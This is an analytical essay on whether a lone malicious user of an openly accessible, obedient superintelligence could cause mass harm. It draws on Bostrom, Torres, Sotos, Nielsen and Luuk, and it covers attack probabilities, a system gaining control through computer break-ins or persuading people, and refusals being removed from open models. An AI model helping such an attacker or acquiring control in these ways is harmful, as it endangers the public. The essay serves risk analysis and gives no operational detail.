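# One Malicious Person with Open Access to a Superintelligence: The Threat and Whether Strict Governance Can Prevent It

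## The scenario and the ideas needed to assess it

Philosophers, AI researchers and heads of AI companies have discussed the misuse of a superintelligent AI by one malicious person as one of the catastrophes that technical progress might cause. In this scenario, an AI system far more capable than any human expert is open to everybody. It obeys whoever is using it, and nobody checks who that is or what they ask for. One user, angry at a former employer, a government or people in general, wants to kill a very large number of people. This user has no laboratory training and no accomplices. The system works out a plan that an amateur can follow, orders what supplies it can, and helps whenever a step goes wrong.

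In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, takes up an argument that the computer scientist Bill Joy made a quarter of a century earlier: large-scale destruction requires both motive and ability, and the world has been fairly safe from individuals because few of them have the ability. A disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but probably cannot release a plague. Amodei fears that giving everyone access to a genius-level AI would remove that barrier.

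Whether anyone could prevent the attack depends on the society around the attacker. One possible answer is a society that has changed along with its machines, where enhanced members have their own superintelligences and strictly regulate how these are used.

### Terms, and how close AI has come

A superintelligence is an AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives a similar definition and sensibly limits it to tasks where "better" has a reasonably clear meaning and people are not already close to the best possible performance, as they are in noughts and crosses.

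Amodei sets a slightly lower bar with "powerful AI", which he defines as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments. Millions of copies could run at once, at perhaps ten to a hundred times human speed. Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* also cites copying as one reason why a machine with only human-level learning ability would surpass people. For a lone attacker, copying means that only computing power limits the amount of help available. Since Amodei's fears already apply to powerful AI, the danger could begin somewhat before a true superintelligence exists.

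Open access means anyone can use the system for any purpose, without refusals, identity checks or monitoring. The closest current equivalent is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the learned parameters so that anyone can run and change a copy.

A transhuman collective is a society whose members govern themselves jointly and have enhanced themselves with technology or joined themselves closely to AI systems or to one another. The term is broad, covering everything from people with somewhat better memories who vote much as people do now to people who share thoughts through implants. No such society exists, so any claim about how one would behave is an extrapolation from ordinary people and present-day machines.

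No AI system met the definition of superintelligence in late November 2026, and estimates of the remaining distance vary widely. Current systems still make basic errors in projects with many steps, according to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, and none has yet developed its own successor without human help. But their best work is remarkable. On 21 November a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of the company's model Claude. Two days later, Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, described the proof as still under scrutiny. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, treated it as established that same week and noted that Anthropic had cut it to 76,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Raj also quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer,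 who thinks models now lack specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation more than intelligence. Forecast timelines have shortened. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that a system able to take over AI research arrives in 2027 at somewhat under half, and Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that some experts think superintelligence itself could come that soon. These forecasts rest largely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues against expecting this to become a runaway process.

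### An obedient system can still be dangerous

Amodei uses an analogy to separate several AI catastrophe scenarios that are often confused. He imagines that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027, and that a national security adviser has to decide what to fear from them. The newcomers might act on aims of their own. This is the problem of misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals that its makers and users never intended. They might instead be mercenaries who serve anyone, so that a terrorist could hire a few. Or a dictator might own all of them and use them to seize power.

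The angry individual belongs to the mercenary story, which is about misuse. Amodei thinks we should probably worry more about the seizure of power than about the terrorist. This ranking matters for any remedy that gives governments new powers to stop individuals.

The stories also call for different defences. Engineers try to prevent misalignment by making an AI reliably do what people ask. Success would not stop a malicious user, and would give that user a more dependable tool. A state that misuses AI has territory and leaders who usually hope to survive, so other states can threaten it. They have much less to threaten when the attacker is a person who expects to die in the attack.

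Nielsen argues that how much power a superintelligence confers matters more than whether that power goes to an operator or to the system itself. A perfectly obedient system could do enormous damage on the orders of a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 14 people with sarin nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Confidence that AI will never rebel is therefore not enough to conclude that all will be well.

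"Aligned" can mean aligned with the user or aligned with people in general. A system with humane values and the firmness to act on them would refuse to help the attacker, so it would not be obedient in Nielsen's sense. Under open access, by definition, the system does not refuse, either because its makers never trained it to or because somebody has removed the refusals. A refusal is a restriction on access, and the hard question is whether such a restriction can hold everywhere and permanently.

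### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The standard work on whether one person could do damage on a civilisational scale, with or without a machine's advice, is about technology in general. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than any particular care.

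He illustrates the idea with a counterfactual history called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both extremely hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. In the counterfactual, a bomb requires only an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

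Szilard would want to keep this secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he would have to tell them why, and each explanation would spread the secret further. Even if he convinced the American government to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, the physicists who lost their jobs would speculate about the reason, and some would guess it. Researchers abroad would discover it for themselves. Confiscating the ingredients would also fail, because glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. Extortionists, nihilists and people who were just curious would start destroying cities. In Bostrom's optimistic version, what remains of society gives up electricity and glass and lives under police raids, paid informants and continuous monitoring. In his pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can put a bomb together any more. Bostrom concludes that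 we were lucky nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost around $50,000 if bought as electricity at five cents a kilowatt hour, so energy was never the obstacle to causing one. He also argues that we can take only limited comfort from the fact that nature has not already produced some simple, ruinous arrangement of matter. Natural processes have tried only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements, at random, while someone who understands the physics can look in the right place. A superintelligence would presumably understand more physics than any physicist, so this comfort is weakest in the case at issue.

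Bostrom's formal statement is conditional. If technological development continues, then at some point a set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Three features define that condition:

- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably detect and stop an individual or small group in the act, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
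- The world has limited capacity for global governance, and so no dependable way to solve coordination problems when vital national security interests are at stake.
- Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" here means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts for over a decade. With more than eight billion people alive, 15 per cent is at least 1.2 billion deaths. Bostrom set the threshold short of extinction because he wanted harm grave enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic countermeasures. An attack that killed a million people would fall far short of this standard, though no lone killer has ever killed that many.

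Small attacks can add up, though, and Bostrom's definition of a Type-1 vulnerability allows for that. The world has one when some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, under the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. Ease and destructiveness trade off. If anyone could make a thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, no single bomber need destroy civilisation, because hundreds of them would each destroy a city. If a small nuclear device took five semi-skilled people a year of work, most cities might survive. Replace the device with a germ that kills billions after a single release, keep the same five people and the same year, and the vulnerability is back, since one success is enough. (Bostrom's scheme has other types, for harms that come from states' incentives to strike first, from the sum of many small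 damaging acts, or from plain accident.)

Superintelligence changes where other technologies fall in this scheme, rather than being a weapon within it. One amateur might be able to manage a project that once took a semi-skilled team a year, and a dangerous invention that human scientists would have reached in fifty years might arrive in five. The extreme case would be the discovery of what Nielsen calls a recipe for ruin, a simple and cheap way for an ordinary person or small group to do catastrophic damage.

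Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen considers this a sound way to proceed, because the question is worth having even without an answer. For comparison, he adds a rough opposite, a friendly world, in which civilisation is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make its end nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as weak as they are. There is a continuum between the two.

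Ordinary experience is a poor guide to where humanity falls on it. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Fires would be practically unknown there, and the inhabitants would find the idea of a planet-wide blaze absurd until they had learned a good deal of chemistry. Yet a little oxygen and a strong spark would set the sands alight, and the magnesium would keep burning by taking oxygen from the carbon dioxide. The example shows that a world can be vulnerable without anyone suspecting it, but it is no evidence that the Earth is such a world. Nielsen also observes that the answer depends partly on circumstances, such as a population's immunity to a germ, and defenders can change these.

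### Four links between a grievance and a catastrophe

Four things must happen for the scenario to end in disaster. Someone must want to cause the harm. That person must get unrestricted access to a capable enough system. The system must provide a way to cause the harm that works in the physical world or in the computers that run it. And the defences must fail, whether they are police, vaccines, secure software or other people's superintelligences. The chance that a given person causes a catastrophe is the product of the probabilities of these four steps, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened.

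Breaking any single link stops the attempt, so a defender who can do little about motives may still stop many attempts by controlling access. But even very reliable measures can fail when many people try. Suppose a thousand people try, and protective measures stop each of them with a probability of 99.9 per cent. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Reducing that chance to one per cent would require measures that let through only about one attempt in 100,000. Partial improvements can also leave the chance of at least one success almost unchanged. For example, halving the expected number of successful attacks from ten to five still leaves that chance above 99 per cent.

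Real attempts would not be independent, because one attempt could make later ones less or more likely to succeed. A failed attack warns the defenders, who may fix the weakness before anyone else finds it. But all the attackers would have access to the same system, and a method that worked for one could work for the next within hours. If the first success is large enough, the defenders get no chance to learn from it.

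## How many people would want to cause a catastrophe

That calculation assumed a thousand attackers. Very few people want to kill a large part of humanity, which was a real protection while only a handful of governments had the means. Open access weakens this protection, because even a very rare motive will turn up somewhere among billions of people.

Let p be the chance that a given person with access would try to cause a catastrophe within some period, say a decade, and let N be the number of people with access. If everyone decides independently, the chance that nobody tries is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one attempt is

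1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each of N people with access has a small, independent probability p of attempting a catastrophe, the probability of at least one attempt is almost exactly 1 − e⁻ᵖᴺ, where pN is the expected number of attempts. This probability stays the same if the motive is a thousand times rarer but a thousand times as many people have access.

| Chance that a given person tries (p) | People with access (N) | Expected attempts (pN) | Chance of at least one attempt |
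|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 1 billion | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 8 billion | 8,000 | practically 100% |

The figure of one in a million comes from Bostrom, who finds it plausible that more than this share of people belong to the "apocalyptic residual", those who would cause a catastrophe and cannot be deterred. That would be more than 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. A group of 1,000 vetted users is far safer than a billion users, even if vetting does nothing to improve their motives, because the group is so much smaller. For a billion users to have only a one per cent chance of including such a person, the rate would have to be one in 100 billion. Nobody could confirm a rate that low, because there are not 100 billion people to examine.

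Bostrom bases his estimate on the diversity of human character and circumstance, not on data. He argues that however imprudent or immoral an action is, some fraction of people would choose it. They might act from ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, delusion or greed (as part of an extortion plot), or just to see what would happen. He notes that malicious hackers already show several of these motives, though he expects far fewer people to be willing to use a nuclear weapon than to break into a computer. The argument makes it likely that the fraction is above zero, but gives much weaker support for a fraction above one in a million. If it were one in a trillion, very probably no one alive today would be in the residual.

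Even so, moderate errors in the estimate have little effect on the risk. Bostrom imagines a technology that lets an average person kill at least a million people, and he treats it as roughly equally likely that each attacker could kill a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everybody. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation is then uncertain by several powers of ten. Halving the number of willing attackers shifts it by only about 0.3 powers of ten, so if the uncertainty covers three to six powers of ten, halving removes some 5 to 10 per cent of the risk, the same range Bostrom gives.

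### When motives are connected

The formula assumes that people decide independently, but they do not, because they live through the same wars and read the same propaganda. Suppose the political climate sets p for everybody at once, and p is equally likely to be zero or two in a billion. The average p is still one in a billion, so the expected number of attempts among a billion users is still one. But the chance of at least one attempt falls from 63 to 43 per cent, and attempts cluster in bad times, when defenders who could have handled one plot may face several.

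Imitation multiplies the attempts that follow the first, but it cannot change the chance of the first. Bostrom expects that after one such attack the idea would be familiar everywhere. If each attempt inspires an average of 0.5 more, the total doubles. Above an average of one, the number of attempts keeps growing until something stops it.

The residual can also grow or shrink with the society around it. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, warns against treating it as a fixed list of people and argues that totalitarianism accounts for a significant part of it. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites an alien invasion of the Earth. He argues that some people absorb a regime's contempt for life, and others come to despise humanity because of what the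 regime did to them. If he is right, heavy surveillance could create some of the enemies it is meant to catch. The mechanism is believable, but his main illustration is a novel and he doesn't measure how large the effect is.

Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, expects environmental decline to enlarge the residual too, by feeding both radical environmentalism and apocalyptic religion. Torres supports this partly with a 2010 poll in which 41 per cent of Americans said that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. I would not read much into this, because practically none of the people who hold that belief try to bring on the end of the world, which makes it a very poor predictor of who would.

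### Who would destroy the world

Researchers have paid much more attention to dangerous technologies than to the people who might use them. *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016) compares two imaginary worlds. The first is full of doomsday weapons that nearly every citizen can reach, but its inhabitants are a peaceable species that almost never resorts to violence. The second has a single such weapon, accessible to a quarter of the population, but its inhabitants are a species of warmongers. The first world is preferable, although anyone who considered only the weapons would choose the second.

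Torres sorts the agents who might deliberately cause an existential catastrophe into five types:

- superintelligent machines with goals of their own;
- idiosyncratic actors, who have a private grievance or delusion;
- ecoterrorists, who want to save the planet from humanity or from industry;
- religious terrorists, above all those who believe they are fighting the final battle;
- rogue states.

A lone user of an obedient system would come from one of the middle three types. Torres thinks idiosyncratic actors, such as the angry former employee, are arguably the most numerous.

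To want human extinction, a person must be what Torres calls omnicidal, wanting every other person dead, and must also place no value on surviving the catastrophe. Most terrorists meet neither condition. Political movements need people to live in the world they want to change, and even a suicide bomber usually dies for a group that is meant to survive. Some sects have wanted to destroy the world, and others have killed themselves, like the 39 members of Heaven's Gate who died in 1997 expecting to board a spacecraft. Torres knows of no notable group that has combined the two aims.

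Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, reclassifies dangerous agents by their goals, whatever their reasons. The four goals are killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. This classification fits the lone attacker better, because any of the four could meet Bostrom's threshold for devastation and only extinction requires a wish to kill everybody.

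### How a smaller grievance could end in a catastrophe

A man who hates his former employer wants the company to suffer, and probably wants its managers to know why. Killing everyone would defeat that purpose. People with such grievances must greatly outnumber people who want humanity dead, so it matters greatly whether their attacks would spread beyond the intended targets.

An attack driven by a limited grievance might not stay limited if the weapon spreads beyond its targets, as an infectious disease released in an office would. Torres describes how an attack with limited aims can become an existential mistake, giving the example of a state that has to judge how many nuclear missiles would defeat its rivals without causing a nuclear winter. Torres also thinks that far more agents could cause such a disaster by accident than would do so on purpose.

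A superintelligence could reduce this danger, but only if the user cares enough to ask it to. Somebody who wanted to harm one company could ask for a method that harms nobody else, and a very capable system should be better at finding one than an angry amateur. Torres also doubts that greater intelligence prevents error at all, since humans have the most developed brains of any animal and have still caused climate change and mass extinction. I don't find this comparison very persuasive, because those harms came largely from billions of people and firms pursuing their own ends, not from one planner miscalculating the effects of one plan.

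An extortionist wants money or concessions and would rather not carry out the threat. To be believed, though, the extortionist may have to build the weapon and perhaps demonstrate it. The victims could then refuse the demands, or the weapon could be released by accident. Torres fears the same kind of accident might happen to a doomsday cult preparing an attack. Bostrom notes that anonymous hackers have already cut off cities' vital services for ransom.

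Other attackers would accept mass death as a side effect. Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, wanted to bring down industrial civilisation and said that the revolution to do so might or might not involve violence. Torres thinks he would probably have pressed a button that brought it down. Billions of people depend on industrial agriculture and transport for food, so the collapse would cause mass death even if that was not its purpose.

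### What the real cases show

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo, is the clearest case of a group that wanted a global catastrophe and worked towards one. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*, it hoped to start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, after which its leader, Shoko Asahara, would emerge as a new Christ. It pursued chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Nielsen describes its aim as killing nearly all humans. Torres reports that Aum expected people with great karma and people under its own protection to survive, so by Torres's definitions even Aum was not trying to cause extinction.

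Bostrom counts Aum as a well-resourced organisation and thinks it would probably have used nuclear or biological weapons if it had obtained them. The sarin attack it did carry out injured thousands of people but was far from a global catastrophe. The Irregular Warfare Initiative concludes that Aum's ambitions often exceeded its abilities, most obviously when it sought a device to cause earthquakes. So at least one organised group has had the motive, and its lack of ability did much to protect everyone else. We can't estimate from one case how common such groups are.

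There is less evidence about individuals. Nielsen uses Anders Behring Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway, to illustrate how much harm one person can do today. Meggitt, who criticises loose talk of "apocalyptic" terrorism, observes that few terrorist acts in recent decades have killed more than a hundred people, and that writers regularly describe groups as existential threats when they clearly are not.

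Torres relies on case histories and asks whether each attacker would have pressed a doomsday button. Torres thinks Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold, who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999, plausibly would have if they had extended their hatred of their schoolmates to the whole world. James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building in 2010 and demanded an end to human births, would probably have sterilised everyone. Marvin Heemeyer fits the argument less well. After a long zoning dispute, he armoured a bulldozer and spent over two hours knocking down buildings in his Colorado town, but he was the only person who died, and residents who sympathised with him said he had taken care not to hurt anyone.

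These answers are guesses, since the men are dead. The Columbine answer depends mostly on its "if", because hating the people at one's school is very different from hating everyone alive. Heemeyer's machine could have killed many people, but if those residents were right, he chose not to use it that way. The cases show that some killers are indifferent to their own deaths, but they don't provide a usable estimate of p.

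### How long a civilisation would last

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, takes the calculation further by adding time. Sotos, a physician, wanted to explain why we see no sign of other civilisations in the galaxy. His model has two quantities. E is the number of individuals, groups or states that control some means of ending civilisation, and P is the chance that any one of them uses it in a given year. The chance that civilisation survives y years is

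(1 − P)ᴱʸ

The median survival time is then about 0.7/(E × P) years, and the average is always below 1/(E × P).

Sotos puts E, the number of people able to end civilisation, at about two today: the leaders of the United States and Russia. Civilisation then has an even chance of lasting a thousand years if each leader has a 0.035 per cent chance per year of ending it. He then considers how far biotechnology could raise E. Between 2008 and 2015, more than 1.5 million author names appeared on papers that PubMed indexes under "genetic techniques", almost 180,000 of them on five or more. If a new technique gave 10,000 people the means to end civilisation, and each had a one in ten million chance per year of using it, the cumulative risk would reach one per cent in about ten years and 50 per cent in about 700. If a million people had the means, for instance hospital staff who engineer viruses for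 cancer patients every working day, each person's yearly chance of using it would have to stay below one in a billion to keep the ten-year risk under one per cent. Sotos suspects that human nature may make so low a chance impossible.

Growth in E, the number of capable people, shortens these times. If E rises by one per cent a year, a median of 600 years falls to about 190.

Open access to a superintelligence that could supply such a means would raise E towards the number of users. With a billion users, P must be no more than seven in ten trillion for the median time to be at least a thousand years. If P is one in a billion, the median is about eight months.

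The model's times are so short partly because it assumes that every attempt succeeds and that the first one ends civilisation. If only one attempt in a thousand succeeded, all the times would be a thousand times longer. Sotos does account for defences by lowering E, but E counts only people who have the complete means, including a way to deliver it, and authorship of a genetics paper is weak evidence of that. He acknowledges that far fewer people actually engineer organisms. He also treats E and P as constant and attackers as independent. He argues that variation in P would make survival less likely than the model predicts. That is correct when independent individuals differ from one another, since one person who is certain to act outweighs any number of harmless ones. But variation from a shared cause that moves everybody's P together makes survival more likely than the model predicts, as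 in the example of the political climate above.

An earlier model by Cooper, which Sotos summarises, does not assume that one attack is enough. In the model, each of ten billion people has a one in ten million chance per year of releasing a germ that kills about half the population, and extinction takes 8,000 years on average. But these inputs also imply about a thousand attacks in the first year. Attacks become rarer as potential attackers die, so presumably only a small number of people are alive for most of those 8,000 years.

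Neither model contains a measurement of P. Both show that P would have to be extremely low for universal access to a reliable means of destruction to be safe, and that conclusion holds even if the other assumptions change greatly. The silence of the galaxy has many possible explanations and is no evidence that P is high.

### Would incompetence still protect us?

The main objection to these calculations is that people who want to cause a catastrophe are usually bad at causing one. They lack technical skill, give up, or cannot find anyone to help them. People with the ability may also be less likely to have the motive, since anyone disciplined enough to finish years of scientific training generally has a career and friends to lose. On this view, the number of people both willing and able to cause a catastrophe is far smaller than pN, and the historical record reflects this.

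I think the objection is right about the past. Aum had money and members and still fell far short of what it wanted. The Columbine attackers made propane tanks into bombs that failed to explode; Torres notes that all 488 students in the cafeteria could have died if the bombs had worked. But the record of small attacks is equally consistent with two explanations: almost nobody wants to kill millions, or a few people do and have been unable to. The record would stay reassuring after everyone got expert help only if the first explanation is true.

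A superintelligence would supply the missing knowledge almost by definition. It would also work out why a plan had failed, which is where amateurs tend to get stuck. Helpers matter because they share the work, and Ćirković suggests that even the easiest forms of mass destruction probably need some minimum number of people acting together. Many copies of one system could do the intellectual share of that work. They would also remove the risk that someone in the group has second thoughts and goes to the police.

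The need for patience also rules out would-be attackers, though less obviously. A project that takes a year requires someone to stay murderous for a year, and most rage does not last that long. If the machine plans the project and keeps it going while its user sleeps or loses interest, the user's resolve has to last only for the steps that need a human decision. The possible attackers would then include people who are murderous for only a week. So p would rise as the task became easier, and an estimate based on people who have persisted with difficult plots would be too low.

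Bostrom observes that a dangerous technology may be so hard to use at first that for several years only specialists in a particular kind of laboratory could misuse it. Screening those few people would reduce the risk appreciably and give everyone else time to prepare. A superintelligence that could coach a beginner through the work would shorten this period and might eliminate it.

Other filters have little to do with intelligence. Materials cost money, and suppliers may refuse to sell them. Living things take time to grow. The attacker has to do the physical work himself unless the system controls capable robots or can hire people who do not know what they are working on. A beginner may be clumsy even with perfect instructions. He also has to trust the machine enough to follow steps he cannot check, some of which could kill him before he harms anyone else.

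## How a superintelligence could turn one person's intent into mass harm

A superintelligence would do little to remove these physical obstacles. Open access therefore adds more to one person's power when more of the work of causing a catastrophe is thinking.

### What the user gets

The most familiar kind of help a superintelligence could give is knowledge. Much of what an amateur lacks is already published, but it is scattered across papers written for specialists. A superintelligence could find the relevant parts, correct their errors and explain them at the user's level. It could also put the steps in order and predict where each might fail.

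One person could get the labour of many by copying the superintelligence. A million copies, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, would do about 27,000 years of one person's thinking in a day if they could divide the work. Often they could not, because later steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

The system could persuade other people to provide labor, money and permissions. It might also invent a means of harm that nobody has thought of. Human experts could supply all of this except perhaps the inventions, but few of them would work for an angry loner, while an obedient system would.

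Nielsen lists the broad kinds of catastrophe that advancing technology might put within reach of a small group: new diseases, new types of bomb, machines that copy themselves out of control, and computer break-ins large enough to make essential services fail. He notes that many people consider disease the most imminent. Only the break-ins need no laboratory or workshop, which could let an attacker move much faster.

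### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen fears there could be a recipe for ruin, a cheap and simple way for an ordinary person to cause a catastrophe. Nobody today knows of one, but this doesn't reassure him much, because powerful technologies have often looked impossible until someone understood the principle. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer of the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, yet he said the atomic bomb "will never go off". Nielsen argues that a competent person who didn't know the new physics had every reason to doubt that two lumps of metal, each light enough to carry, could destroy a city.

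Whether a procedure is ruinous can depend on what people invent first. For example, building a missile shield before long-range missiles spread would leave the world in a different position from building one afterwards. But Nielsen also thinks there may be "dominant" recipes, which are extremely difficult to defend against in any circumstances. His clearest example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface. No shelter or vaccine would help, so the only protection would be to suppress the branches of science that lead to it. He considers this recipe logically possible but implausible.

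He takes self-replicating machines more seriously, and says something like them has transformed the Earth at least twice, first when life began and again when microbes filled the air with oxygen. These cases show that runaway replication is physically possible, but they are poor models for a weapon because the oxygen took many millions of years to build up.

Sceptics reasonably ask for a concrete example, but Nielsen gives three reasons why none can settle the matter, which he calls persuasion paradoxes. If people can describe a route to catastrophe in detail, discovering it doesn't take superhuman intelligence, so it can't illustrate what a superintelligence would add. A sufficiently convincing argument would probably make people act to prevent the disaster, so the disaster would never happen and confirm the argument. And the most direct way to convince anyone is to publish a workable plan,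 which most people who worry about the danger are wisely reluctant to do.

The three paradoxes explain why the lack of an example is weak evidence of safety, but they aren't evidence of danger, because they would hold equally well if no recipe for ruin existed. Nielsen believes that people will probably discover such recipes if science continues under present institutions, and that superintelligence would make this happen sooner. He does not argue for this in detail. He attributes the disagreement partly to training, saying that physicists and chemists have a sense of how much potential is hidden in matter, while economists have a better sense of scarcity. That may well be true, but an outsider can't tell from it whose sense is right.

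### Old dangers in more hands

An essay in Breakthrough Journal presents the opposite intuition, that new risks usually look a lot like old ones and their remedies are less novel than either alarmed or dismissive people think. Its two writers say they are not AI experts. Their view comes from spending much of their careers separating apocalyptic environmental claims from real risks. They want analysts to examine how a disaster would actually happen.

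They illustrate the problem with a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, on whether AI could cause human extinction. RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads, though a war might still kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people. It considered extinction through deliberate heating of the climate plausible because an AI might secretly manufacture very potent greenhouse gases on a huge scale. The essay asks why an AI that could hide that much industry could not also make more warheads. The question is fair, and it shows how much such scenarios depend on what their inventors assume the AI can do.

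The essay does, however, describe AI as a powerful tool that governments, criminals and others could use to do terrible damage, and it criticizes speculation about machines with wills of their own for drawing attention away from this danger. It also rejects extinction as the standard for judging safety. Both positions are consistent with the concern about a malicious user.

Past experience is a weaker guide to the means of attack. Humans invented and operated the technologies in the historical record, so it contains no evidence of what happens when a technology needs neither human inventors nor human operators. But the scenario doesn't require a new kind of weapon, since even a system that only passed on existing expertise would let more people use the dangerous technologies that already exist.

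### Intelligence, knowledge and control

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, offers a way to separate what a clever system can do by thinking from what it can do only by acting. He gives an agent three scores between 0 and 1. I is its intelligence, meaning its skill at choosing ideas that turn out to be right. K is the usable knowledge it has for the task. C is its control, the set of actions it can actually carry out with its tools, permissions and physical access. Its impact is

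IKC + KC + C

The first term stands for impact through discovery, the second for impact through following known procedures, and the third for impact through sheer authority, without much understanding. Luuk's example of the third is an ordinary man who inherits an autocratic state and does enormous harm. He uses Archimedes to show that intelligence is not enough without knowledge. Archimedes was brilliant, but he could not have arrived at the theory of relativity because he lacked two thousand years of mathematics and measurement.

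The three terms sum to C(1 + K + IK), so an agent with no control has no impact, and doubling its control doubles its impact. Raising its intelligence from zero to the maximum increases its impact by at most half, but this limit comes entirely from giving the three terms equal weight. Luuk calls the formula an accounting device, not a calibrated law, and it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence that control matters more than intelligence.

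A lone attacker starts with an ordinary person's control: a computer, some money and a pair of hands. The danger is that the system uses its intelligence and knowledge to gain more control, for instance by breaking into machines or persuading people. Luuk counts any such gain as an increase in C.

For a catastrophe to come fast, by which he means within minutes to a couple of weeks, a superintelligence must exist, it must have the necessary knowledge or get it quickly, it must quickly turn that knowledge into control over something destructive enough, and somebody must misuse the result. Open access and a malicious user supply the beginning and the end of this chain. What remains uncertain is how quickly the system can gain knowledge and control, and Luuk describes three routes:

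- Something capable of causing a catastrophe already exists, and only a narrow check on who may use it stands in the way.
- The whole attack takes place inside computers, where the system can test ideas and gain access at machine speed.
- The attacker has to develop a new physical means of harm. Luuk thinks the fast version of this route fails, because experiments take months or years.

Luuk addresses the fear that a superintelligence could overwhelm the world within days. A year's delay is decisive against that scenario, but it protects less against a patient attacker whose preparations nobody notices.

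### How much faster a superintelligence would be

Luuk puts a limit on the advantage that intelligence gives in research. Imagine an agent that tests one hypothesis at a time. With probability b it picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a share r of the hypotheses would pay off, its chance of a useful pick is b + (1 − b)r. When two agents have skills b₁ and b₂, the first finds its next useful result faster by a factor of

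M = [b₁ + (1 − b₁)r] / [b₂ + (1 − b₂)r]

Luuk sets b₁ at 0.9 for a superintelligence and b₂ at 0.1 for a regular agent.

| Share of hypotheses that pay off (r) | Speed-up (M) |
|---|---|
| All of them | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.05 | 6.2 |
| 0.01 | 8.3 |
| Close to 0 | Almost 9 |

When half of all ideas work, a blind guesser succeeds half the time, so even an agent that always chose perfectly would be only twice as fast. When almost none work, the regular agent wastes most of its tests and the better one doesn't. But the speed-up can never exceed b₁/b₂, which is nine here, however hard the problem is.

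Luuk then simulated the search. Each run contained 100 possible discoveries and 900 ideas that led nowhere. An agent could test some of the discoveries only after making others. The agents began with a tenth of the discoveries already made. A digital test took one unit of time and a physical test took 100. In some runs Luuk added ten checkpoints where the agent had to wait for authorisation. He averaged the time to reach the last useful discovery across 100 runs.

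| Setting | b = 0.009 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.9 | Speed-up of 0.9 over 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 575 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital with checkpoints | 732 | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 54,272 | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical with checkpoints | 58,688 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Without checkpoints, the superintelligent agent needed about as long as ten tests take in either setting. That is about ten minutes if a digital test takes a minute, but nearly ten weeks if a physical test takes a week. Intelligence reduces the number of wasted experiments but does not shorten the experiments that remain. Because of this physical bottleneck, even an agent that always chose perfectly took 902 units in the physical setting.

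The checkpoints slowed the superintelligent agent proportionally more because it had so little wasted time to begin with, but it still finished well ahead of the regular agent. In the digital setting, they slowed the superintelligent agent by a factor of almost five and the regular agent by a factor of 1.6.

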